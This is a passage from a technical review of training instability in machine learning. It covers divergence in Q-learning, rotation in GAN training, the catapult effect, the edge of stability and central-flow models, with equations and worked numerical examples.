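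The absence of unbounded growth in the Atari runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because those runs used Adam. This adaptive optimiser limits how far each weight can move in one update, so the weights could not grow exponentially as w does under the plain rule. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) counts adaptive optimisers among the usual tricks for stabilising these networks. The paper analyses when a linear approximation to the update brings value estimates closer together, and uses that analysis to build an algorithm that trained stably on simulated robot control without those tricks.

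### Target networks and gradient corrections

DQN's remedy is a target network, a copy of the weights that computes the targets and stays fixed between occasional refreshes. This turns training into a series of ordinary regression problems, each with a stable step size. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that soft divergence occurred much less with target networks, but that target networks only slow the divergence in the two-state example.

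If the copy holds the weight w⁻, the regression settles at w = 2γw⁻, so at γ = 0.99 every refresh multiplies the weight by 1.98. With η = 0.1 and a refresh every 1,000 updates, the weight still diverges, but far more slowly than without a copy, where it grows by a factor of about 10⁴⁰ over the same 1,000 updates. In Baird's example, the model can fit its frozen targets exactly, so each sufficiently long period between refreshes multiplies the seventh value by 0.99. The method then converges, although it takes 459 refreshes to bring the error below 1%.

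*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that target networks make training steadier but do not change the solution it converges to. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives the sharpest recent result for Q-learning with fixed features. The maximum in the target makes the analysis harder, because the matrix that governs the error changes whenever a different action has the highest estimate. Lee therefore bounds the worst growth rate over every possible sequence of these matrices. If fully solving each regression against a frozen target is stable by this test, all sufficiently long refresh periods give convergence to the exact solution the features allow, at a constant step size below an explicit limit. Intermediate periods have no such guarantee, so refreshing the target less often is not always safer.

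Settai and colleagues proved convergence for two-layer neural networks in the limit of very large width, if noise and regularisation pull the weights towards the solution for the current target faster than the target moves. This approach biases the learned values, but they bound the bias. Neither result covers standard DQNs, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood in theory.

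Another reply is to restore a real loss. Baird's residual algorithms move towards gradient descent on the TD error itself, but they are slow and need two independent samples of the next state. Gradient-corrected methods such as GTD2 and TDC, from 2009, instead descend the part of the average TD error that the features can represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that they pose this as a problem with two sets of weights, one minimising and the other maximising. In the two-state example, with updates only at the first state and γ = 0.99, GTD2 becomes

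y ← y + η(0.98w − y) and w ← w − 0.98ηy

The extra weight y estimates the TD error, and w moves in the direction that reduces it, because the update includes the effect of w on the target, which rises more than the prediction when w rises. With equal step sizes, the method converges for any η below about 1.04. Such methods also removed the divergence on Baird's counterexample, as Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*. But they need a second set of weights, and they were not widely used by 2018.

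### Rotation in two-player training

In the GTD2 equations, y rises with w while w falls with y. Only the −y term makes them settle. Without it, they would behave like the standard failing example of two-player training, the game f(x, y) = xy, in which x moves to lower f and y moves to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. Simultaneous gradient steps give

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

After each update, the squared distance from the solution is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each update multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per update and 145-fold over 1,000 updates.

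With infinitely small steps, the point travels round a circle. No single loss can describe this motion, because the loss would have to fall all the way round and yet return to its original value at the start. Real steps follow the tangent, so each one ends slightly outside the circle. The eigenvalues are ±i, so there is no damping, and a smaller step size cannot make the point converge. In reinforcement learning, the multipliers that enforce constraints can circle against the policy in the same way.

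Generative adversarial networks (GANs) made this a practical problem. A GAN trains a generator to turn random numbers into samples, such as images, while a discriminator trains to distinguish them from real data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduced the generator and discriminator to one parameter each. All the real data sit at the number 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives a number x the score ψx. The slope ψ pushes the generator towards 0 and keeps steepening until the generator gets there, so it is steepest when the output is correct and pushes the generator past 0. With the standard loss the eigenvalues are ±i/2, so simultaneous updates spiral away from the solution at every step size, and alternating updates circle it.

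Larger GANs can behave similarly if the real data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible samples, as natural images probably do. The loss then does not flatten the discriminator in directions that lead away from the data. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved local convergence in 2017, but they assumed that the data fill the space, which is why the two results differ.

In their 2017 work, Mescheder and colleagues had also measured the eigenvalues of a small GAN trained on data that formed eight clusters in a circle. Under ordinary training, the GAN's output jumped between clusters for 20,000 updates without settling. Near the solution, most eigenvalues lay very close to the imaginary axis. By the limit given earlier, an eigenvalue of −0.01 + i allows a step size of at most 0.02, whereas −0.01 alone would allow 200. With the complex eigenvalue, reducing the error to 1% of its starting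 value would take about 92,000 updates even at the best step size, about 0.01.

### How to damp the rotation

The extragradient method, from the 1970s, takes a trial step, measures the gradients there and then applies them from the original point. When xy is minimised over x and maximised over y, this adds −η²x to the update of x and −η²y to that of y, where η is the step size. These terms are a small pull towards the solution. Each update multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. Optimistic steps use twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the gradient's recent change and gives nearly the same pull without a trial step.

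Shugart and Altschuler (2025) found in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that plain gradient steps can also converge if some go backwards. They proved that a schedule fails on xy if its step sizes are constant, if they are never negative, or if they are always equal for both players. Their own schedule uses +h for x and −h for y, then reverses both signs. Together, the two updates multiply both coordinates by 1 − h².

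| Method on xy, step size 0.1 | Gradient evaluations per update | Distance after 1,000 updates, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1 | 145 |
| Alternating steps | 1 | stays near 1 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic steps | 1 | 0.006 |
| Alternating negative steps | 1 | 0.007 |

On games of this type with many dimensions, a tuned version of the negative schedule reaches the best rate possible for any gradient method, but it fails on nonlinear problems. For those, Shugart and Altschuler give a randomised schedule and prove that it works for convex-concave games, in which each player faces a bowl-shaped problem when the other player's strategy is fixed. GANs do not generally meet this condition. Even for simpler two-player zero-sum games with bilinear payoffs, the best attainable rate is not fully understood, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties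 for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

Other methods change the objective. Consensus optimisation (Mescheder and colleagues, 2017) makes both players also reduce the size of their combined gradient. It converged smoothly on the eight clusters. On a standard set of small images, its losses stayed almost constant, while those under alternating updates fluctuated strongly. But a common measure of image quality improved at a similar rate under both methods and ended only slightly higher with consensus optimisation, so a fluctuating loss was a poor guide to output quality.

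A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes in the discriminator. In the one-parameter GAN, it subtracts ½ρψ² from the discriminator's objective, which moves the eigenvalues to −ρ/2 ± √(ρ²/4 − ¼). With this penalty and ρ up to 1, simultaneous updates are stable at any step size η below 4ρ. In 2018 Mescheder and colleagues proved local convergence for more general GANs, under suitable assumptions, with a penalty on either real or generated samples. They used the penalty on real samples to train a GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

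The proof applies only near the solution. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, extended it to a loss that scores each generated sample relative to a real one. But when they trained on images with 1,000 distinct types and penalised only real data, training diverged quickly, even when they varied the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100. Generated samples are far from real ones early in training, so a penalty on real data does little to limit the discriminator's slope near them. Penalising both kinds of sample made training stable with either loss. The generator produced all 1,000 types with the relative loss, but only 693 with the original loss. A simplified modern network trained with the relative loss also outperformed the widely used StyleGAN2 on a standard set of face images.

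## Neural networks trained beyond the classical limit, 2018 to 2021

Most neural-network training reduces a single fixed loss, so it has none of the feedback or rotation that destabilises value learning and GANs. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers measured curvature during training and found that the standard explanation of why such training works fails for full-batch gradient descent on many ordinary networks. According to that explanation, the step size η is small enough to keep the sharpness below the classical limit of 2/η.

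### How the step size steers curvature

In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018), Wu, Ma and E trained two small networks with full-batch gradient descent on squared error. One classified pictures of clothing and the other distinguished aeroplanes from cars, each with 1,000 training images. For each step size, they trained from five random starts until the loss was below 0.0001, then measured the sharpness.

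| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Average final sharpness, clothing | Average final sharpness, aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Gradient descent can only settle where the sharpness is at most 2/η, so none of these values breaks the classical limit. But the limit does not explain why most of them lie so close to it. Runs with larger steps found much flatter solutions, so such solutions existed, yet runs with smaller steps ended at sharp ones. Wu and colleagues suggested that sharp solutions might be more numerous. Another possibility was that sharpness rises during training until the step size stops it, and final values alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

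In *A Walk with SGD* (2018), Xing, Arpit and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, with full batches for 40 updates. They computed the loss at ten points on the straight line between the parameters before and after each update. After about 15 updates, the loss along each line fell and then rose again. After about 20, successive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions. The parameters were jumping from one wall of a valley to the other, while the loss at the valley floor steadily fell. On a quadratic loss, such jumps begin once the sharpness exceeds 1/η, which is only half the stability threshold, so they did not prove that the run had crossed that threshold.

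Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues of image and language networks, mostly in minibatch training. Sharpness rose early in training to a peak and then levelled off or fell, and larger step sizes gave lower and earlier peaks. They then took a partly trained network and removed the component along the sharpest direction from every later update. The network reached about the same loss as before, but in a sharper region. When they kept only that component, the network moved to a flatter region but its loss rose. Movement along the sharpest direction therefore kept the curvature lower. When they trained one network on about 2,500 images with full batches, its sharpness grew until its accuracy suddenly dropped, which they took as a sign of instability.

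Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) turned these observations into a simple model in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*. They assumed that sharpness rises while training is stable and falls when it is not. In this model, sharpness climbs to a "break-even point" and goes no higher. With full batches, that point is 2/η, where η is the step size. On a small image network, the highest sharpness they measured was 26 at a step size of 0.1 and 211 at 0.01, compared with 2/η values of 20 and 200. But these runs used minibatches, which have a different stability condition, so the agreement did not confirm the full-batch prediction.

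### The catapult effect

All of this still left open what happens above the threshold. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges there. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed that a neural network can instead move to a flatter region and converge. Their simplest model is a network without nonlinearities that has one training example, with input 1 and target 0. With a single hidden neuron, it has two weights and the output f = w₁w₂. The loss is ½f², and its gradient is (fw₂, fw₁), so one update gives

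w₁ ← w₁ − ηfw₂ and w₂ ← w₂ − ηfw₁

Let λ = w₁² + w₂². This is the squared length of the gradient of f, and at a minimum, where f = 0, it equals the sharpness. Multiplying the two new weights together gives the new output, and adding their squares gives the new λ:

f ← f(1 − ηλ + η²f²)

λ ← λ + ηf²(ηλ − 4)

Both equations are exact. While f is small, the first reduces to the classical rule with multiplier 1 − ηλ, so f grows if ηλ exceeds 2. In the second, λ falls whenever ηλ is below 4, by an amount proportional to f². So if ηλ is between 2 and 4, the oscillation in f grows, which makes λ fall faster, until λ is low enough for the oscillation to die out.

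Take w = (1.6, 0.1) and η = 1. Then λ starts at 2.57, above the threshold of 2.

| Update | f | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 2.57 | 0.013 |
| 1 | −0.247 | 2.53 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.364 | 2.44 | 0.066 |
| 3 | −0.477 | 2.24 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 1.84 | 0.116 |
| 5 | −0.291 | 1.33 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 0.073 | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| 7 | −0.007 | 1.09 | 0.00003 |

The loss rises about ninefold in four updates, by which point λ has fallen below 2. Three updates later the loss is close to zero. A linear analysis at the starting point instead predicts that every update multiplies f by −1.57, so f would keep growing in magnitude. The run also ends at a much flatter minimum, with λ = 1.09, than very small steps would reach from the same start. Very small steps keep w₁² − w₂² constant and so lead to a minimum with λ = 2.55.

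This model converges whenever ηλ starts below 4. Each update lowers λ by at least ηf²(4 − ηλ₀), where λ₀ is its starting value. Because λ can't become negative, the reductions can't total more than λ₀, so f² must shrink to zero. If ηλ starts above 4, each update raises λ. From w = (2.1, 0.1), where λ is 4.42, the loss goes from 0.022 to about 20 in four updates and then diverges.

Lewkowycz and colleagues analysed the model with a large number n of hidden neurons. The η²f² term in the first equation and the whole change in λ are divided by n, so f has to grow to about √n before the curvature changes much. That takes a number of updates proportional to log n, which is still small for realistic networks. If n is infinite and the number of updates is fixed, λ never changes, and every step size above 2/λ₀ makes the loss grow. The theory of infinitely wide networks, which treats them as linear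 in their weights, therefore could not predict the effect.

The model predicts three ranges of step size η: ordinary convergence below 2/λ₀, the catapult effect from there to 4/λ₀, and divergence above that. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with several layers, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss rose for fewer than ten updates and then fell, and the curvature λ dropped below 2/η. But networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, could still be trained at step sizes up to about 12/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not know why but suggested that ReLU might provide a second way to reduce curvature.

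With a fixed number of updates, the networks did best on new images at step sizes in the catapult range. That comparison favours large steps, because small ones cover less distance. Lewkowycz and colleagues also held the number of updates times the step size constant and lowered the step size at the end. One large network still did best in the catapult range under these conditions. A smaller one performed equally well across the range of step sizes, and its accuracy was unrelated to the curvature of the minimum it reached, so flatter minima did not consistently mean better predictions.

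These experiments all used squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a catapult effect with two losses common in classification, but only when the separability of the two classes met certain conditions.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues studied runs that start below the threshold, rather than above it as in the catapult effect. They used full batches so that random sampling could not obscure the result. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, trained on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. The neurons used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

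Cohen and colleagues first chose a step size of 2/600, which puts the threshold at 600, and trained the network with squared error until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout and never reached 600. They named this tendency progressive sharpening.

They then trained the same network with a step size of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillation grew, as the linear analysis predicts. The loss kept falling while the oscillation was too small to affect it, then spiked about 215 updates after the crossing. The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss came back down and kept decreasing over longer periods, though it rose at some updates.

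In each run at other step sizes, the sharpness also rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above it. The loss fell smoothly until the sharpness crossed 2/η and unevenly after that. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. It also explains why Wu and colleagues had found final values so close to 2/η. The sharpness had risen until it reached the limit, which could happen even if sharp solutions were not more numerous.

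Two further observations showed that the step size limited the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues let one run reach its plateau at 200 and then, at update 6,000, cut the step size so that the threshold became 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. They also compared runs with different step sizes at equal values of the step size times the number of updates. The sharpness curves coincided until each run reached its own threshold, so up to that point the runs followed the same path at different speeds. This path is the gradient flow, which gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. The transformer they tested did not follow it so closely.

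The result held for eleven small fully connected and convolutional networks, with both squared error and cross-entropy (a loss based on the probability the network assigns to the correct answer). It also held for a transformer that predicted words, for networks without nonlinearities, and for three standard image networks trained on all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at a different threshold, which matched the one derived for that method by linear analysis. Measuring sharpness on all the data took too much computation in the largest experiments, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 images, or from 2,500 examples for the transformer.

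A smaller step size can keep the whole run below the threshold, but training then takes many more updates. For the image network whose sharpness climbed past 2,200 along the gradient flow, a stable run would have needed at least 16,622 updates. At a step size of 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 updates. Cohen and colleagues concluded that, for standard networks on this dataset, every reasonable step size leads to the edge of stability.

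### Which standard assumptions fail

Much of the theory of gradient descent relies on the descent lemma, which guarantees a falling loss only while the curvature stays below 2/η. At the edge of stability, the curvature is above 2/η on the training path itself, so the guarantee no longer applies, even if the assumption is limited to a region near the path.

According to some proofs about neural networks, full-batch training lowers the loss at every update. Researchers often attributed any rises they saw in practice to minibatch noise. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the loss rose repeatedly even without this noise.

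Quadratic approximations also fail, as Cohen and colleagues found in a direct test. At six moments in a run, three before the crossing and three after it, they replaced the real loss with its best quadratic approximation at the current parameters and continued training. Before the crossing, training on the approximation gave almost the same loss as training on the real loss. After the crossing, gradient descent quickly diverged on the approximation but continued to make progress on the real loss. Whatever prevents divergence therefore depends on how the curvature changes from place to place, which a quadratic leaves out.

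LeCun and colleagues' rule for choosing the step size also fails. Progressive sharpening lowers the rule's limit of 2/S, where S is the current sharpness, until any fixed step size of practical use exceeds it. Cohen and colleagues also tested the rule's recommended step size, resetting it to 1/S at every update. These steps lowered the loss every time, but they shrank as the sharpness rose. Training was slower than with a step size fixed at 1/S₀, where S₀ is the initial sharpness, even though the fixed steps often raised the loss. This comparison used only one network, although a variant with 1.9 in place of 1 gave the same result.

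None of this makes the threshold irrelevant. It still predicts when oscillation begins and where the sharpness levels off.

### Where the pattern varies

The sharpness stays a tiny amount above 2/η with squared error and a small but visible amount above it with cross-entropy, for reasons that Cohen and colleagues could not explain. With cross-entropy, the sharpness also usually drops near the end of training, which they could explain.

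In a two-class problem, each example contributes to the sharpness through two factors. One is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, which corresponds to λ in the catapult model. The other is the curvature of the loss as a function of that output, which is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Late in training, most examples have a high p, and the network can lower the loss further just by enlarging its last-layer weights. The first factor keeps growing, but the second shrinks faster, so the sharpness falls. With squared error, the second factor is constant, so this drop does not occur.

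Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness along the gradient flow rose more in deeper networks and with more training images, and less in wider networks. In a shallow or very wide network, or on an easy task, sharpness may rise so little that it never reaches the threshold for a reasonable step size. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) also lists depth and dataset size as key factors in sharpening, but omits width because findings on its effect conflict.

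Exceptions also occur at the start of training. In some networks with ReLU neurons, the loss stopped falling steadily slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the corner in ReLU makes local curvature a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away. Networks that combined squared error with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, sometimes started very sharp and became much flatter as soon as training began. In minibatch training, sharpness tends to stay lower and need not settle at any fixed value.

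### Why sharpness rises at all

Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. The two-weight model suggests part of an answer if its target is 1 instead of 0. Starting from w = (0.5, 0.5), the output has to grow from 0.25 to 1. Gradient descent with small steps increases both weights to 1, which raises λ from 0.5 to 2. Each layer's weights multiply the effect of changes in the other layers' weights, so a network whose outputs must grow also becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights.

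Li, Wang and Li developed a similar account in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022). In their experiments, sharpness and the size of the last layer's weights almost always rose and fell together. Networks usually start with outputs that are too small, and moving those outputs toward the targets enlarges the last layer's weights. They proved that sharpness rises in this way for two-layer linear networks, under several assumptions about the data and the training path. Their analysis used squared error, and they described much of their explanation for general networks as heuristic.

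Sharpness can rise for a different reason in classification. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, from certain starting points, the sharpness of a very small network rises at every update until it exceeds 2/η. It rises because the predicted probabilities p for some examples move toward 1/2, which increases the factor p(1 − p). The opposite happens at the end of cross-entropy training, when this factor shrinks and sharpness drops.

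According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening occurs only if a network's initial sharpness is below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective step size leaves room for sharpness to increase.

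## Why the oscillations stay bounded, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 experiments did not explain why oscillations at the edge of stability die down instead of growing without limit. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced this to the third derivative of the loss, which makes oscillation across a valley also push the parameters towards places where the valley is less steep. The catapult model is a two-weight case of this effect, but the new derivation applies generally to smooth losses whose sharpness varies from place to place.

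### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

Let u be the top eigenvector of the Hessian, with length 1, and S the sharpness. Suppose that the parameters sit a distance x along u from some reference point w̄. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term is the ordinary slope. The second makes the parameters jump back and forth across the valley. A quadratic approximation includes only these two terms. The third term contains ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. It appears because S is the curvature along u, and third derivatives measure how curvature changes as the parameters change.

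Gradient descent moves against all three terms. The second changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two updates. The third depends on x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every update at distance x includes a gradient step towards lower sharpness, with step size ½ηx². The step size is negligible while x is small, but it grows a hundredfold when x grows tenfold.

Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two numbers: x, and the amount y by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

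x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is −∇L·∇S, the strength of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of ∇S. The first equation is the classical rule for a quadratic. In the second, sharpness rises while |x| is below √(2α/β) and falls while |x| is above it.

The loss ½sx² − s gives exactly these equations with α = β = 1. It has two parameters, x and s, and s is also the curvature along x. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and a run from x = 0.5 and s = 20 goes as follows.

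| Update | Size of x | Curvature s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 20.8 |
| 17 | 1.45 | 21.2 |
| 26 | 2.97 | 19.7 |
| 33 | 1.32 | 18.4 |
| 43 | 0.30 | 19.1 |
| 52 | 0.18 | 19.9 |

The curvature climbs past the threshold of 20, and the jumps in x start to grow. Once x is larger than √2, at update 17, the curvature falls. The jumps keep growing until the curvature drops below 20, and then they shrink. When they are smaller than √2 again, the curvature rises and the cycle repeats. After a change of variables, the equations for this cycle are the ones ecologists use for predators and prey, with the oscillation as the predator and excess sharpness as the prey.

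The smaller x is when the sharpness crosses the threshold, the further the sharpness overshoots, because it has longer to climb before the oscillation is big enough to stop it. For small step sizes, the quantity z − ln z + y²/α stays constant throughout the cycle, where z is x² divided by 2α/β. If x starts at a tenth of its equilibrium size √(2α/β), the sharpness peaks about 1.9√α above the threshold, and the oscillation reaches 2.5 times its equilibrium size. If x starts at a thousandth, the sharpness peaks about 3.6√α above the threshold, and the oscillation reaches 4.1 times its equilibrium size.

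### Gradient descent with a limit on sharpness

Over a full cycle, the oscillation cancels the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness, while training continues to make progress in the other directions. Damian and colleagues showed that the resulting path stays close to that of a procedure that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. After each ordinary gradient step, this procedure moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint and where the loss has no slope along u.

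The loss in a real run is then roughly the loss on the constrained path plus x²/η. The constrained path never goes above the threshold, so a version of the descent lemma applies to it and its loss falls at every update. The x²/η term rises and falls with the oscillation. It dominates over a few dozen updates, but it stays bounded, so the loss still falls in the long run. Large steps speed up training despite the instability because the constraint blocks movement in only two directions, and the run can take long steps in all the others.

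The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the threshold and that all the others stay below it by a fixed margin. It also assumes progressive sharpening rather than deriving it, and it requires that the third derivative not change too quickly or couple the other directions too strongly. Even under these conditions, the guarantee lasts only for a number of updates proportional to 1/(η√α). The length of a single cycle scales the same way, so the theorem covers a short stretch of training and does not show that the run converges.

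In experiments, the agreement lasted much longer. Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on sentences from film reviews, all with squared error. Their equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, and that distance stayed small throughout training. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled near its equilibrium size. Some other runs, especially those with logistic loss, violated one of the conditions, a bound on the fourth derivative, and needed a more general version of the equations.

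### The central flow

In their later work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues averaged out the jumps and derived a differential equation for the smoothed path, which describes where training goes without following every jump.

Write each position as w + xu, where w is the local average over time and x averages to zero. Averaging the gradient expansion removes the term in x and keeps the term in x²:

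dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Time counts updates, and σ² is the average of x², or the variance of the oscillation. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues used the observation that sharpness stops rising at 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness on this path changes at the rate

dS/dt = η(α − ½βσ²)

Setting the rate to zero gives σ² = 2α/β, the only value that holds the sharpness at the threshold. In the worked example, σ² is 2, and x² averages 1.98 over the cycle's 53 updates.

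Substituting this σ² into the flow removes only the component of the gradient along ∇S. The smoothed path therefore follows the boundary of the stable region, much as the constrained procedure does. This derivation is shorter than the proof by Damian and colleagues, but it is informal and assumes that sharpness levels off.

The central flow also extends to several oscillating directions, with a covariance matrix replacing σ². This matrix must keep every Hessian eigenvalue from rising past 2/η, and it may contain oscillation only along eigenvectors whose Hessian eigenvalue is exactly 2/η. These requirements determine the matrix, and solving a small optimisation problem at each step gives its value. If no eigenvalue has reached the threshold, the matrix is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. If ordinary descent would lower an eigenvalue at the threshold, that eigenvalue can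 fall below 2/η.

The main test case was a Vision Transformer, an image network, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 updates, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value after about 3,600. The real parameters stayed close to the central flow but kept moving away from the gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation along each of three directions, although the individual jumps looked erratic. Cohen and colleagues also predicted smoothed loss curves accurately for a range of other architectures and at several step sizes. The predictions were worse at very large step sizes and after large loss spikes. Small errors in the predicted variance could also add up over a long run. Both spikes and these errors were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

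The loss on the central flow falls steadily because the flow follows the downhill direction with the blocked part removed. The remainder can be short or zero, but it never points uphill. The measured loss is higher because the real parameters are on the walls of the valley while their average moves along the floor. With one oscillating direction, the average gap between the two losses is σ²/η, which is 20 in the worked example. Part of the loss on a training curve therefore comes from oscillation and would disappear if one averaged the weights or lowered the step size.

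In this description, a larger step size makes training move faster and confines it to a smaller region. In one standard setting, Damian and colleagues found that full-batch training with larger steps gave better predictions on new data.

### Four refinements from 2026

The central flow keeps sharpness at exactly 2/η once it reaches that value. In real training runs, sharpness first overshoots this threshold and oscillates around it. Several papers from 2026 add this motion to the model or identify when it can safely be ignored.

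*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod. The midpoint moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends, and a second equation governs the rod's length and direction. The method needs only gradients and Hessian-vector products, so it avoids the central flow's optimisation problem. It also uses the loss at the positions the run visits instead of an expansion around the average.

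Regis and Chewi illustrate the bounded oscillation with the loss ½Sx² − ¼Qx⁴, whose curvature decreases away from the centre. If S exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, the predicted oscillation has size √((S − 2/η)/Q). With S = 21, Q = 1 and η = 0.1, this is 1, and gradient descent settles into jumping between 1 and −1. On a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, Rod Flow and the central flow were orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent's actual path than gradient flow was. Rod Flow did better than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat worse on the other two. However, they started these comparisons only after each run had passed the turbulent period in which it first reaches the threshold.

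*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models that period with three coupled equations. The centre of the oscillation again follows the average gradient at its two ends, and its direction turns towards the top eigenvector. Its size x grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η, so it takes time to respond when the sharpness S crosses 2/η. This delay produces the overshoot and the damped swings that follow. The sharpness then settles near 2/η without a separate constraint to hold it there. In tests on four architectures with small subsets of CIFAR-10, the model tracked both the general path and the swings, although the timing of the swings depended on the details of the numerical calculation.

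The delay also suggests two ways to soften the loss spike that can occur at the threshold. In simulations of Edge Flow for a three-layer network and 400 images, Marion suppressed the spike by moving the centre in smaller steps. Preventing the oscillation from becoming too small beforehand reduced both the overshoot and the spike, as the conserved quantity above predicts. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the top eigenvector in large-scale training, but has not tested this.

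*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow as the limit of gradient descent when the loss has the form g + εh, where g is a steep valley with a flat floor and εh is a gentle slope along it. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. The parameters cross the valley at every update, the cycle of self-stabilisation takes about 1/√ε updates, and movement along the floor takes about 1/ε updates. In this limit the path is the central flow, and σ² is the average of x² over one cycle. The derivation matches terms of equal size without bounding the error, so it strongly supports the central flow but does not prove it.

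This analysis also explains when the cycles die out. In the worked example each cycle is larger than the last, since x starts the second one at 0.18 instead of 0.5. Berthier shows that adding a large enough term in x³ to such a loss makes the cycles shrink. The cycles also shrink in networks as long as only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, though it is not known why. When a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the fluctuations grow and persist. Holding two eigenvalues there generally requires the fluctuations to have a particular covariance matrix, which has three independent entries. A steady oscillation in a plane has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match all three entries. The oscillation therefore has to keep changing so that its average covariance matches the required matrix.

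Rod Flow and the central flow turned out to be averages of the same process over different lengths of time. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived both from a function of two positions:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) had introduced this function earlier in the year as the edge coupling. Its derivative with respect to w is zero exactly when a gradient step from w gives w′. If its derivative with respect to w′ is also zero, a step from either position gives the other, so the pair is either a fixed point or a two-point cycle, such as 1 and −1 above. Rod Flow follows if the midpoint descends this function while the distance between the ends ascends it. Rod Flow averages over single jumps but keeps the cycles, and averaging over whole cycles as well gives the central flow.

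The new derivation also corrected the original Rod Flow, which failed when a run first reached the threshold, as Marion had pointed out. The original rod included the steady downhill drift as well as the oscillation, and the two are about equally large at that moment. The corrected rod tracks only the oscillation, and it followed a fully connected network through the transition. Below the threshold the oscillation should shrink towards zero, but rounding errors keep it at around 10⁻⁸. The corrected rod needed a similar floor, because without one the simulated run stabilised later than the real one. Regis and Chewi also derived both flows for momentum and for Adam.

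### Whether sharpness has to reach the threshold

All of these flows describe what happens once the sharpness reaches 2/η. Litman argues that the edge coupling also explains why the sharpness reaches that value from any starting point.

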